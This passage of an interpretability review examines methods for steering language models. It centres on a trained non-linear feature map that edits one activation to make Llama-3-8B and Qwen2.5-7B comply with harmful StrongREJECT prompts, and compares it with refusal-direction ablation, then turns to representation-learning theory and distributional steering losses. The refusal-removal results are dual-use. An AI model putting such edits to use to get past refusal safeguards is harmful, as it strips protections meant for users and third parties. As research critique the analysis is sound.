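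These studies follow Arditi and colleagues in choosing the refusal direction partly by output tests. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits the choice to directions from the first 80% of the layers with a KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless prompts. Kim computes directions from average activations and applies none of these output tests.

### A one-coordinate swap through an invertible network

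Kim edits a single site in each prompt. The site is the third token from the end at layer 10 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the fourth token from the end at layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting layers from zero. Both tokens belong to the formatting that follows the user's request. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features were most active on such tokens in their two models, so these tokens are a plausible place to intervene. Kim chose the exact positions heuristically and lists this as a limitation.

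At that site, a feature map $f$ turns the activation into new coordinates. The map is an i-ResNet, a type of neural network built so that it can run backwards. It consists of two blocks of the form

$$\phi(z) = z + g(z)$$

where $g$ is a small network with 128 hidden units. Kim limits $g$ so that when two inputs are a certain distance apart, their outputs are at most 0.6 times that distance apart. Each block can then recover its input $z$ from its output $y$ by starting with $z = y$ and repeatedly computing $z \leftarrow y - g(z)$. If $g(z) = z/2$ and $y = 3$, for instance, the successive estimates are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and they close in on the right answer, 2. For Llama the two blocks have about 2.1 million parameters, whereas a single direction has 4,096.

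The training prompts are the 2,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful ones described above. Each training step pairs a harmful base prompt, which the model refuses, with a harmless source prompt, which it answers. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for their activations at the chosen site, the swap copies only the first coordinate:

$$h' = f^{-1}\Big(f(h_b) + \big[f(h_s) - f(h_b)\big]_1\, e_1\Big)$$

The subscript 1 denotes the first coordinate, and $e_1$ is the unit vector along it. The model then continues from $h'$ with its weights frozen.

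With a non-linear map, the direction of an edit can depend on the base activation. Take the toy map $f(h_1, h_2) = (h_1,\; h_2 + 0.5|h_1|)$, and suppose the source's first coordinate is 2. For the base activation (−2, 0), the map gives (−2, 1), swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (2, 1), and the inverse returns (2, 0). For the base activation (0, 0), the map gives (0, 0), the swap gives (2, 0), and the inverse returns (2, −1). The edits are therefore (4, 0) and (2, −1), which point in different directions even though the same source value was copied in both cases.

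A linear map can't do this. If $f(h) = Wh$ and $w_1$ is the first row of $W$, the swap simplifies to

$$h' = h_b + \big(w_1^\top (h_s - h_b)\big)\, u, \qquad u = W^{-1}e_1$$

Every edit then lies along the same vector $u$, and only its length depends on the prompts.

When testing the trained map, Kim sets the first coordinate to the same value for every test prompt, its average over the harmless training prompts, instead of pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one.

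### The loss

The loss reads the effect of the swap at later sites. Let $v_s$ be the difference in means at a downstream site $s$, taken as answered minus refused, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of sites that pass the AUC threshold. Writing $\mu_s^+$ for the average projection of the answered prompts and $h_s^{\text{int}}$ for the activation after the swap, the loss for one pair of prompts is

$$\ell = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(0,\; \mu_s^+ - v_s^\top h_s^{\text{int}}\big)$$

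This is a hinge loss, which falls linearly until a site's projection reaches a threshold, here the site's average, and is zero from there on. The directions, sites and averages stay fixed during training. Only a site whose projection is below its average contributes a gradient, which is $-v_s$ with respect to the site's activation and passes back through the frozen layers to the map's parameters.

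Kim chose the hinge to keep training from concentrating on a single site. Suppose the average is 3 at each of two sites, and the edited projections are 9 and 0. Summing the plain differences, average minus projection, would give a loss of −6 + 3 = −3, which is lower than the loss of 0 for two sites exactly at their averages. The hinge loss is 0 + 3 = 3, so the excess at one site can't make up for the shortfall at the other.

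But the hinge loss treats natural examples as falling short. For example, at one site two refused prompts might project at 0 and 2, and two answered prompts at 1 and 5, which average 3. The table shows the effect of an intervention that shifts both refused prompts' projections by the same amount.

| Prompts | Projections | Average projection | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, no shift | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
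| Refused, shifted by 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Refused, shifted by 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Refused, shifted by 3 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Answered, unedited | 1 and 5 | 3 | 1 |

The answered prompts have a loss of 1, because one of them lies below their own average. A shift of 2 gives the refused prompts the same average as the answered ones, but the loss is still 0.5, so training continues. It stops at a shift of 3, where the loss reaches zero and the refused prompts have a higher average than the answered ones. A shift of 30 would also give a loss of zero. More generally, if the projections of answered prompts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their own hinge loss averages about $0.4\sigma$, so activations with a loss of zero are more consistently "compliant" than those of prompts the model answers.

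Using the average as the threshold conflicts with the purpose of an interchange intervention, which is supposed to carry over the source's actual value. If the source is the answered prompt that projects at 1, a perfect swap would leave the edited prompt at 1, with a loss of 2. With the other source, the loss would be 0. A map that transferred the feature exactly would therefore have an average loss of 1, and training would push it to exaggerate the feature. Using each source's own projection as the threshold would remove this mismatch.

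The sum also weights sites unequally. The gap between the average projections of the two sets at a site is

$$\mu_s^+ - \mu_s^- = v_s^\top\big(\bar{h}_s^+ - \bar{h}_s^-\big) = \lVert v_s \rVert^2$$

because $v_s$ is itself the difference between the two means. If the means are 2 apart at one site and 10 apart at another, the gaps are 4 and 100, so at the start of training the second site contributes about 25 times as much to the loss. Kim's formula doesn't rescale $v_s$. Even if it did, the gaps would still be 2 and 10. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so sites near the output probably dominate.

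Directions at late sites may mostly encode the first word of the reply. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, Kim doesn't mention excluding the last layers, so this loss may partly act as a token loss, even though it doesn't use token probabilities.

Kim doesn't report the threshold or the number of sites that passed it in either the main text or the appendix, but one can calculate an upper limit on that number. In Llama, an edit after layer 10 at the third token from the end can affect 21 later layers at three prompt positions, or 63 sites. In Qwen, the limit is 13 layers at four positions, or 52 sites. These limits assume that the loss uses one activation per layer and only prompt tokens. The filter may have removed anywhere from none to nearly all of these sites, so it is unclear how widely the loss is spread over the model.

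### Changing the map and the edited sites

Kim tested the trained map on StrongREJECT's 313 forbidden prompts. It scored about as well as adding or ablating the difference-in-means and RDO directions. The two comparisons below are more informative about the loss.

| Intervention | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear map, one site | 0.813 | 0.760 |
| Linear edits at every loss site | 0.689 | 0.415 |
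| Linear map, one site, same loss | 0.010 | 0.072 |

Kim did no training for the second row. At every site in $\mathcal{S}$, the edit moved the activation along $v_s$ until its projection equalled $\mu_s^+$. If each edit takes account of the earlier ones, the hinge loss is zero by construction. Setting the projections directly was enough to get useful answers to many prompts, so the scores of 0.689 and 0.415 are evidence that the projections influence compliance, which a high AUC cannot establish.

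The same scores show that a loss of zero doesn't guarantee the best result. The non-linear map scored higher than the direct edits on both models, by 0.345 on Qwen. Kim concludes that the map does more than align the projections, which change as a consequence of its edit. Two other explanations are possible too. Directly editing dozens of activations may have made some replies incoherent, which would also lower the score. The map may also have pushed projections well beyond $\mu_s^+$, which the hinge loss permits and the direct edits don't do. Reporting the trained map's projections and separating refusals from incoherent replies would help decide between these explanations.

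For the third row, Kim retrained $f$ with the same loss but required it to be linear, and the intervention almost stopped working. So the loss alone can't explain the success of the non-linear version. But the comparison is weaker evidence about linear interventions in general than it may seem, because the linear map adds a multiple of one vector at one token, while the linear baselines that work well edit every token. Kim also reports only the final scores, not how far the linear map lowered its training loss. If the loss stayed high, either the map was too simple to reach the targets or the optimiser failed to find a good solution. If it fell almost as far as it did for the non-linear map, the loss would be a poor guide to behaviour.

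The loss can rely on linear directions even when $f$ needs non-linearity, because a direction can be good enough to detect a feature without being the right path for changing it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) similarly found that a linear classifier could separate language models' representations of instructions, but that the causal effects of those representations combined non-linearly.

Kim also moved the intervention from layer to layer, retraining the map each time. It was largely ineffective in early layers, worked best in the middle and declined towards the end. Kim takes this as a sign that the map captures something located in the middle layers and can't succeed just anywhere. However, the loss uses only downstream sites, so moving the intervention also changes the loss. Late layers leave few sites for the loss to use and few layers to act on the edit. This shortage can't explain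 the poor results in early layers, which have the most downstream sites. It would take separate evidence to show whether a flexible map finds an existing feature or creates one.

No experiment has yet been run that keeps the site and the non-linear map but trains with an output loss, such as the cross-entropy on RDO's target answers. If the score stayed near 0.8, the activation loss would only save the work of producing target answers. A much lower score would be direct evidence that reading activations gives a better training signal. Kim names stylistic shifts as a use for the loss but tests only refusal.

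### The size of the edit

The non-linear intervention's clearest advantage is that it edits one activation per prompt. Kim measured the size of an intervention by adding up the distance it moves the activation at each edited site. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, and its last column divides the total by the number of sites.

| Intervention | Sites edited per prompt | Total size | Size per site |
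|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, ablated | 54,778 | 2,898.7 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means, added | 572 | 1,816.2 | 3.2 |
| RDO direction, ablated | 59,396 | 1,812.1 | 0.03 |
| RDO direction, added | 619 | 1,964.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-linear map | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The total for the non-linear map is less than a hundredth of that for any linear baseline, and Kim infers that the map captures the feature more precisely. But the total is lower only because the map edits fewer sites. At the site it edits, it moves the activation slightly further than adding a direction does.

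That number depends on the length of the text, because addition edits every token of the prompt and reply. A reply twice as long has a larger total even if the intervention is no stronger. Ablation makes about 96 edits per token, three in each of Llama's 32 layers. Most are tiny, because earlier edits have already removed most of the component along the direction.

A change of 3.5 is also not obviously small. If Kim added the difference in means with a coefficient of 1, then 3.2 is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the layer in question. An edit of 3.5 would be about as large as that distance, although Kim's site may be in a different layer with a different scale.

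The total also leaves out everything the edit changes later in the run, even though the loss is designed to make one edit shift activations at many downstream sites. Editing a single site is still useful in practice because it requires only one change before the model starts to write, but that doesn't mean the edit affects little besides refusal.

Testing precision would require measuring behaviour that should not change. Wollschläger and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, and Yeo and colleagues with mathematics and science questions. Kim reports no such measure. The loss also has no retain term, so nothing in training penalises changes the map makes to other abilities. Setting the coordinate to its harmless average might have little effect on ordinary prompts, whose coordinate should already be close to that value, but Kim reports no results for them.

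A short edit can also move an activation to a place where natural activations don't occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre, even though each coordinate is a natural value. They measured the same effect for mean-difference edits, SAE reconstructions and an extension of distributed alignment search.

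Such a displacement is harmless to the output if it has no effect on later layers. But it can also activate pathways that natural inputs don't, and Grant and colleagues built small networks in which these pathways produced the expected answer for the wrong reason. The length of the edit doesn't distinguish the two cases. Grant and colleagues propose adding a loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In the Alpaca price-comparison experiment, this loss reduced the displacement without lowering accuracy. Kim's hinge loss has no such term, and because it is zero above the average, an edited projection can go far beyond the natural range without penalty.

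## Whether a flexible feature map finds a feature or creates one

Kim concludes that the trained map "uncovers a non-linear feature inside the model". A map with two million parameters could also have succeeded by pushing the model into compliance through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. The map would work for steering in either case, but it helps explain how the model decides whether to refuse only if the model already uses the feature.

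In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interchange interventions trained on a model's output. They proved that if the feature map can be any invertible function, one can match a network to any algorithm for its task. They also trained feature maps that produced such matches in networks with random weights.

### The theorem and its proof

As in distributed alignment search, one assigns each of the algorithm's intermediate values its own coordinates in the feature map and checks whether swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. According to the theorem, invertible maps that make every such swap agree exist for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

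- The inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer (input-injectivity), so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights have this property with probability 1.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation from which the network ranks it above all others (output-surjectivity). This can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.
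- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's values in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are 1 shows how the proof works. It has four possible inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and by injectivity they have four different activations. The map can send these activations to the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, so one can use it to look up any intermediate value.

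With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 2), which no input produces. The inverse map has to send (4, 2) to some activation, but we can choose which. If we hypothesise that this coordinate holds the first input, the algorithm now has 1 and 1, so we choose an activation that makes the network answer "true". If we hypothesise that it holds the second input, the algorithm still has 0 and 1, so we choose one that makes the network answer "false". Output-surjectivity guarantees that both activations exist. Both hypotheses therefore pass for the same network, although they contradict each other.

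With infinitely many texts, the map must not run out of activations to assign. Because the network is continuous, any activation that clearly leads to an answer has a small region around it that leads to the same answer. That region contains uncountably many points, and there are only countably many swaps, so an unused point is always available. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

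The inverse map thus works as a table of answers, and the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs.

### Maps trained on random networks

To see what training finds in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps, reversible neural networks (RevNets) of various sizes, and swaps of individual units. In their hierarchical equality task, a small network receives four short vectors and has to compute whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers match. Guessing would be right about half the time.

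In a trained network, linear maps fitted an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, but they were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. RevNets were close to perfectly accurate in every layer, so whether the equalities seemed harder to find deeper in the network depended on the choice of map. In networks with random weights, the most flexible maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

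But no kind of map fit an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors; accuracy stayed near 50%. A RevNet trained on 1,000 examples got over 99% of those examples right, but one trained on 1.28 million didn't exceed 55% even on its training data. The network being studied gave no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs the same activations, so the activations probably contained the information. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet lacked the capacity to use it.

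The second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. RevNets reached perfect accuracy at every model size when the models' weights were random. They also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

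These models can't solve the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. A high score is still possible because it depends only on the answers after a swap, and the map can supply the computation that the model lacks.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect accuracy before and after that point. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in the model's training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

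All these scores come from test examples not used in training. In a further experiment, accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. What the maps had learned carried over to new sentences only if the names in them had appeared in training.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps miss any feature that a model stores non-linearly. More flexible maps can find such features, but without a limit on flexibility a researcher can fit almost any algorithm to the model, and there is no agreed way to set that limit.

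### How much applies to a loss on activations

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss losses on activations, but three of their conditions hold in Kim's set-up. Prompts are countable, a single coordinate at a single site easily fits into the network, and the models already refuse or answer the training prompts as required.

Injectivity is less certain. Kim's map reads one token position, but the proof for transformers covers all the positions in a layer. Sutter and colleagues only conjecture that injectivity also holds at a single position. Kim's task hardly depends on injectivity, though. In indirect object identification, some swaps should change the answer and others should leave it unchanged, so the map has to extract the relevant fact from the source. In Kim's training pairs, the right outcome is always compliance, and during testing the coordinate is a constant. This makes the task easier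 to solve with an artificial edit.

Output-surjectivity has no direct equivalent for Kim's loss. For that loss to reach zero, one edited activation has to bring the projections at all the selected sites up to at least their averages. Such an activation may not exist for every harmful prompt, because later tokens can still attend to the unedited request. If one exists and puts every projection above its average by some margin, the rest of the proof applies. By continuity, nearby activations also have zero loss, so the inverse map can assign a different one to each swap.

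The theorem also assumes a map of unlimited complexity, and Kim's map is far from that. Each of its two blocks multiplies the distance between any two points by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6, so the whole map multiplies it by between 0.16 and 2.56. The inverse can therefore increase a distance by a factor of at most 6.25. A table of answers may have to send neighbouring coordinates to activations that are far apart, which this limit often prevents. The limit still allows a simpler artificial solution, such as a smooth push that happens to work on most harmful prompts. RevNets are invertible by construction and don't need such a limit.

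### Early layers, one coordinate and new prompts

Kim's main defence is that the intervention largely fails in early layers, which suggests that the map can't create a feature in every layer. The failure does show that the map's power is limited. However, Sutter and colleagues found that later layers were easier to align than earlier ones even in untrained networks, so a difference between layers is not enough to show that a map has found a learned feature. A map can also fail because it lacks capacity, as the vector-copying algorithm shows.

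Swapping only one coordinate doesn't, in principle, prevent the map from creating a feature, because the proof uses only one coordinate for each intermediate value. In practice, it makes creating one harder. On hierarchical equality, accuracy rose with the number of coordinates swapped, and the result of over 80% in random networks came from swapping eight of 16 coordinates for each value. Kim swaps one of 4,096 in Llama, which is some evidence against the most artificial solutions.

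Kim's map also works on prompts from a different dataset than the one used in training, so it hasn't just memorised its examples. The maps for random models passed a weaker version of this test, with new sentences but familiar names. Leaving a whole category of harmful requests out of the training data, then testing the map on that category, would be closer to testing with unfamiliar names. Even if the map passed, that would show only that the edit works widely, and an artificial route could work just as widely if harmful prompts produce similar activations at the edited token.

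The failure of Kim's linear map on models that do refuse is ambiguous too. It would happen if refusal depended on a non-linear feature, but also if the non-linear map had created a feature instead of finding one. In Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability more closely than the accuracy of RevNets did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model stores the information linearly, but they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps may also add something of their own, since they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

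### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear swaps had already raised a similar concern. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, which they call an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

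The reply works through Makelov and colleagues' example, a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden values are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. On ordinary inputs, only $h_3$ affects the output, because $h_2$ is always zero and $h_1$, which also equals $x$, has a weight of zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the source's. Judged by the output alone, the swap succeeds completely, but it took the information from $h_1$, which the output ignores, and passed it through $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

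According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues look for such cases by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the next layer and repeating the swap with what remains. If the effect is much weaker, they count the original result as an illusion. Wu and colleagues object that (0, 0, 1), the direction of $h_3$, also fails this test, although both sides accept it as genuine. What remains of it is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

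They add that the original code rescales the remainder to unit length, which they think makes the gap even larger. In this example, rescaling closes the gap, because a swap along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5. The suspicious direction has the same rescaled remainder, so it also gets 5. The test therefore rejects the genuine direction without rescaling but accepts both directions with it.

Wu and colleagues also make a wider argument that doesn't depend on this calculation. The activations that inputs produce fill only part of the space, in this case the line $(x, 0, x)$, and there is no reason for that part to be perpendicular to every direction that has no effect on the next layer. They therefore regard the effects as facts about the network's geometry, which interpretability methods ought to find. The two sides partly want to explain different things, since the network can pass a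 value through $h_2$ but doesn't when it copies an ordinary input.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 was right 91.6% of the time, but swaps along the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layers reached at most 4.2% accuracy. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. In the residual stream, they reached about 70% accuracy with a single direction at the layer where the information appears.

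Makelov and colleagues used a continuous measure, the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the two names. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, this decrease is about 50%, although the model still gives the same answer. A loss on projections has the same weakness, since it can fall considerably before the reply changes. Kim's StrongREJECT scores are therefore better evidence than a low training loss.

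In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair overfits it, and that the experiment tests only a trivial algorithm, which returns the source's answer. Kim avoids the overfitting, but Kim's loss also tests a nearly trivial algorithm, in which every swap leads to compliance. The hypothesis would be more demanding if it also covered pairs in which the source is a refused prompt and the swap should therefore lead to refusal.

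### Controls for a trained map

Four controls would help to distinguish a feature the model uses from one that training created. The table shows which of them have results.

| Control | Output loss (Sutter and colleagues) | Activation loss (Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | Flexible maps succeeded | Not reported |
| Shuffled contrast labels | Not reported | Not reported |
| Maps of graded complexity | Individual units, linear maps and RevNets of several sizes | One linear and one non-linear map |
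| Behaviour the model lacks | Maps partly succeeded on small trained Pythia models | Not reported |

A control with a randomly initialised Llama would have to compare losses, because the model would write gibberish and score zero on StrongREJECT whatever the map did. One would compute new directions and averages from the random model's activations, train a map, and measure what share of the initial loss it removes. If the share were similar in the trained model, a falling loss would not be evidence that the model had learned a refusal feature.

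Shuffling the labels completely would leave almost no average difference between the two sets, and the AUC filter might then reject nearly every site. It would be better to keep the original directions and sites but draw both the sources and the bases from refused prompts. The sources would then contain no compliance to transfer, so a map that only carries over an existing feature should fail. A map that works as a lookup table could still succeed, because combining one prompt's coordinate with the remaining coordinates of another still gives a combination that no prompt produces. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same problem with classifiers trained on activations, and that one of the controls for memorisation used there has since been applied to causal methods.

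Comparing feature maps of different complexity is most informative when one trains the same maps on both trained and random models. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the success of the one- and two-layer RevNets depended on something the model had learned, but the success of the eight-layer RevNet did not. Kim could look for a similar range of complexity by varying the number of blocks and hidden units.

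A base model that developers haven't yet trained to refuse is a natural choice for the last control. Weng and colleagues found that activations in such models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so one could build Kim's loss in a base model even though it has no refusal to remove. If training lowered the loss as much as it does in the chat model, the loss would probably be measuring harmfulness or topic instead of refusal.

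## Matching whole distributions of activations, and the case of style

Kim's hinge loss compares each edited projection with a single average, so it doesn't account for how activations vary across prompts. Other losses compare the whole distribution of edited activations with the distribution on examples that already show the behaviour. These losses first became popular for image style, which poses the same problem as refusal because no single pixel marks an image as a watercolour.

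### A style loss for images

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, redrew photographs in the style of a painting. They ran both images through a network trained to recognise objects. At every position in an image, each layer of such a network computes one number per filter, and a filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour. With $F_{ik}$ for the output of filter $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix is

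$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large if filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix contains no information about where those places are. It therefore describes textures and combinations of colours but not the layout of the scene. If a layer has $N$ filters and $M$ positions, and $A$ is the painting's Gram matrix, the style loss for that layer is

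$$E = \frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)^2$$

The full objective sums this loss over several layers and adds a content loss, which keeps the new image's activations at one layer close to the photograph's. Gradient descent then changes the new image's pixels while the network stays frozen. This method trains an input rather than an intervention, but the loss requires no definition of style and is smooth in the activations.

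Take a layer with two filters, one for red and one for stripes, and images with only two positions. The first image has a plain red patch and a striped patch of another colour, so its activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second has a patch of red stripes and a blank patch, which gives (1, 1) and (0, 0). The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) in both images, so a difference in means would be zero. The Gram matrices do differ:

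$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Exchanging the two patches of either image leaves its matrix as it was.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, showed that this loss compares two distributions. They treated the vector of filter outputs at each position as one sample, with $x_1, \dots, x_M$ from the new image and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from the painting. Multiplying out the squared difference between the Gram matrices and dividing by $M^2$ gives

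$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k,l} (x_k^\top x_l)^2 + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k,l} (y_k^\top y_l)^2 - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{k,l} (x_k^\top y_l)^2$$

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic for testing whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. It compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. A function called a kernel, here the squared dot product, defines similarity. For the two small images, the three terms are 0.5, 1 and −1, which sum to a discrepancy of 0.5.

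The kernel determines which differences between the distributions are measured. With a plain dot product instead of its square, the discrepancy becomes the squared distance between the two means, so the difference in means used for refusal directions belongs to the same family. The squared version compares averages of products and can miss other differences, such as a difference in means. For example, the values 1 and 7 have the same sum of squares as 5 and 5, but the first pair has a mean of 4 and the second a mean of 5. Li and colleagues also transferred style with other kernels and by matching only each filter's mean and variance, so the Gram matrix is one of several summaries of a distribution that work.

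### One-dimensional Wasserstein distances

In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained interventions on language models and image generators with a distributional loss. They call their method linear end-to-end activation steering (LinEAS) and published a revised version of the paper at NeurIPS as *LinEAS*. The method needs a set of source prompts that show the unwanted behaviour and a set of target prompts that show the wanted one, but the prompts don't have to be paired.

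After each chosen layer $\ell$, the method inserts a map that rescales and shifts every coordinate of the activation separately:

$$T_\ell(z) = \omega_\ell \odot z + b_\ell$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Source prompts run through the model with all the maps in place, and target prompts run through the unedited model. Suppose there are $n$ prompts of each kind. For every coordinate $j$, one sorts the $n$ source values and the $n$ target values, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and averages the squared differences:

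$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_{(i)j} - v_{(i)j}\big)^2$$

This is the squared Wasserstein distance in one dimension. It measures the least work needed to turn one set of values into the other, where the work of moving a value is the square of the distance it moves. The loss sums this over all coordinates and layers. The gradient can pass through the sorting because a small change in the maps leaves the order the same, so each source value is pulled towards its current partner.

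Suppose a coordinate is 0 and 2 on two source prompts and 1 and 5 on two target prompts, the same numbers as in the hinge loss example. The pairs are 0 with 1 and 2 with 5, so the squared distance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The table compares this distance with the hinge loss, whose threshold is the target average of 3.

| Edit to the source values | Result | Squared Wasserstein distance | Average hinge loss |
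|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Add 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add 3 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Set both to 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Double and add 1 | 1 and 5 | 0 | 1 |

The best possible shift, adding 2, gives the two sets the same mean but leaves a distance of 1 because the target values are more spread out. Doubling and adding 1 also corrects the spread, bringing the distance to zero. The edits rank differently under the hinge loss. It is 1 when the edited values match the targets exactly, but zero when both prompts end up with the same value, which would erase any difference between them. A shift of 30 would also have a hinge loss of zero, although its squared Wasserstein distance would be 785.

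Scaling and shifting can always match one pair of values to another. With 32 values on each side, some difference in shape usually remains, because the map can only stretch and move the distribution.

The loss treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't measure how coordinates vary together. In the example of red and stripes, each filter has the values 0 and 1 in both images, so the summed Wasserstein distance between the images is zero, although their Gram matrices differ. Similarly, if a feature lies along a direction involving many coordinates, a difference in its average will appear in the separate coordinates, but a difference in its spread may not. Later layers can make up for some of this, because they combine coordinates and the loss measures their activations too.

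Comparing whole vectors would avoid this weakness, but distances between distributions are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions from a few dozen samples. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the method, reports that summing one-dimensional distances gives more robust estimates and better results than Sinkhorn divergences, which compare whole vectors.

### Fitting the layers together

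LinEAS builds on Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues presented in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025). Linear-AcT uses the same kind of map but fits each layer's map separately. For each coordinate, it fits a straight line through the sorted source and target values, using a formula rather than gradient descent.

Separate fitting can go wrong because an edit in one layer changes the input to the next. Suppose a source prompt has the value 1 in the first layer and a target prompt has the value 2, and the second layer doubles its input, giving 2 and 4. Fitted separately, the first map adds 1 and the second adds 2. When both are applied, the source value goes from 1 to 2, doubles to 4, and ends at 6 instead of the target value of 4. Linear-AcT can reduce the problem by fitting the layers in order, each on activations that the earlier maps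 have already changed. In the example, the second map would then do nothing. But the first map would still be fitted without accounting for its effect on later layers. Joint training gives each map a gradient from its own layer and all the later ones.

LinEAS puts a map immediately before every point where it measures the loss, so each map can adjust the measured numbers directly. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the model itself passes the behaviour from layer to layer. Kim's intervention edits one site and measures the loss at others, so a change in the loss is better evidence of an effect inside the model.

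A penalty on the number of edits narrows this gap. A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 leave a coordinate alone, so Rodríguez and colleagues penalise departures from those values:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda_1\sum_\ell \big(\lVert\omega_\ell - 1\rVert_1 + \lVert b_\ell\rVert_1\big) + \lambda_G\sum_\ell \sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\lVert\omega_\ell - 1\rVert_2 + \lVert b_\ell\rVert_2\big)$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of coordinates in layer $\ell$. The first sum favours editing few coordinates, and the second favours leaving whole layers untouched. After each gradient step, the training procedure moves every shift towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to exactly zero if it would cross over. If that amount is 0.1, a shift of 0.05 becomes 0 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.4. It treats the scales the same way around 1, and the second sum shrinks the parameters of a layer as a group.

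On Qwen 7B, the penalty cut the share of edited coordinates to about 1%, while toxicity stayed about as low as when all of them were edited. Scores on general tests improved slightly. Any match at the other 99% of coordinates must come from the effects of those edits carrying through the network.

### Toxicity from 32 sentences a side

The main test on language models was toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful text. Toxicity is only partly implicit by the definition used for refusal, because a list of slurs and swear words would identify much of it but would miss a politely worded insult.

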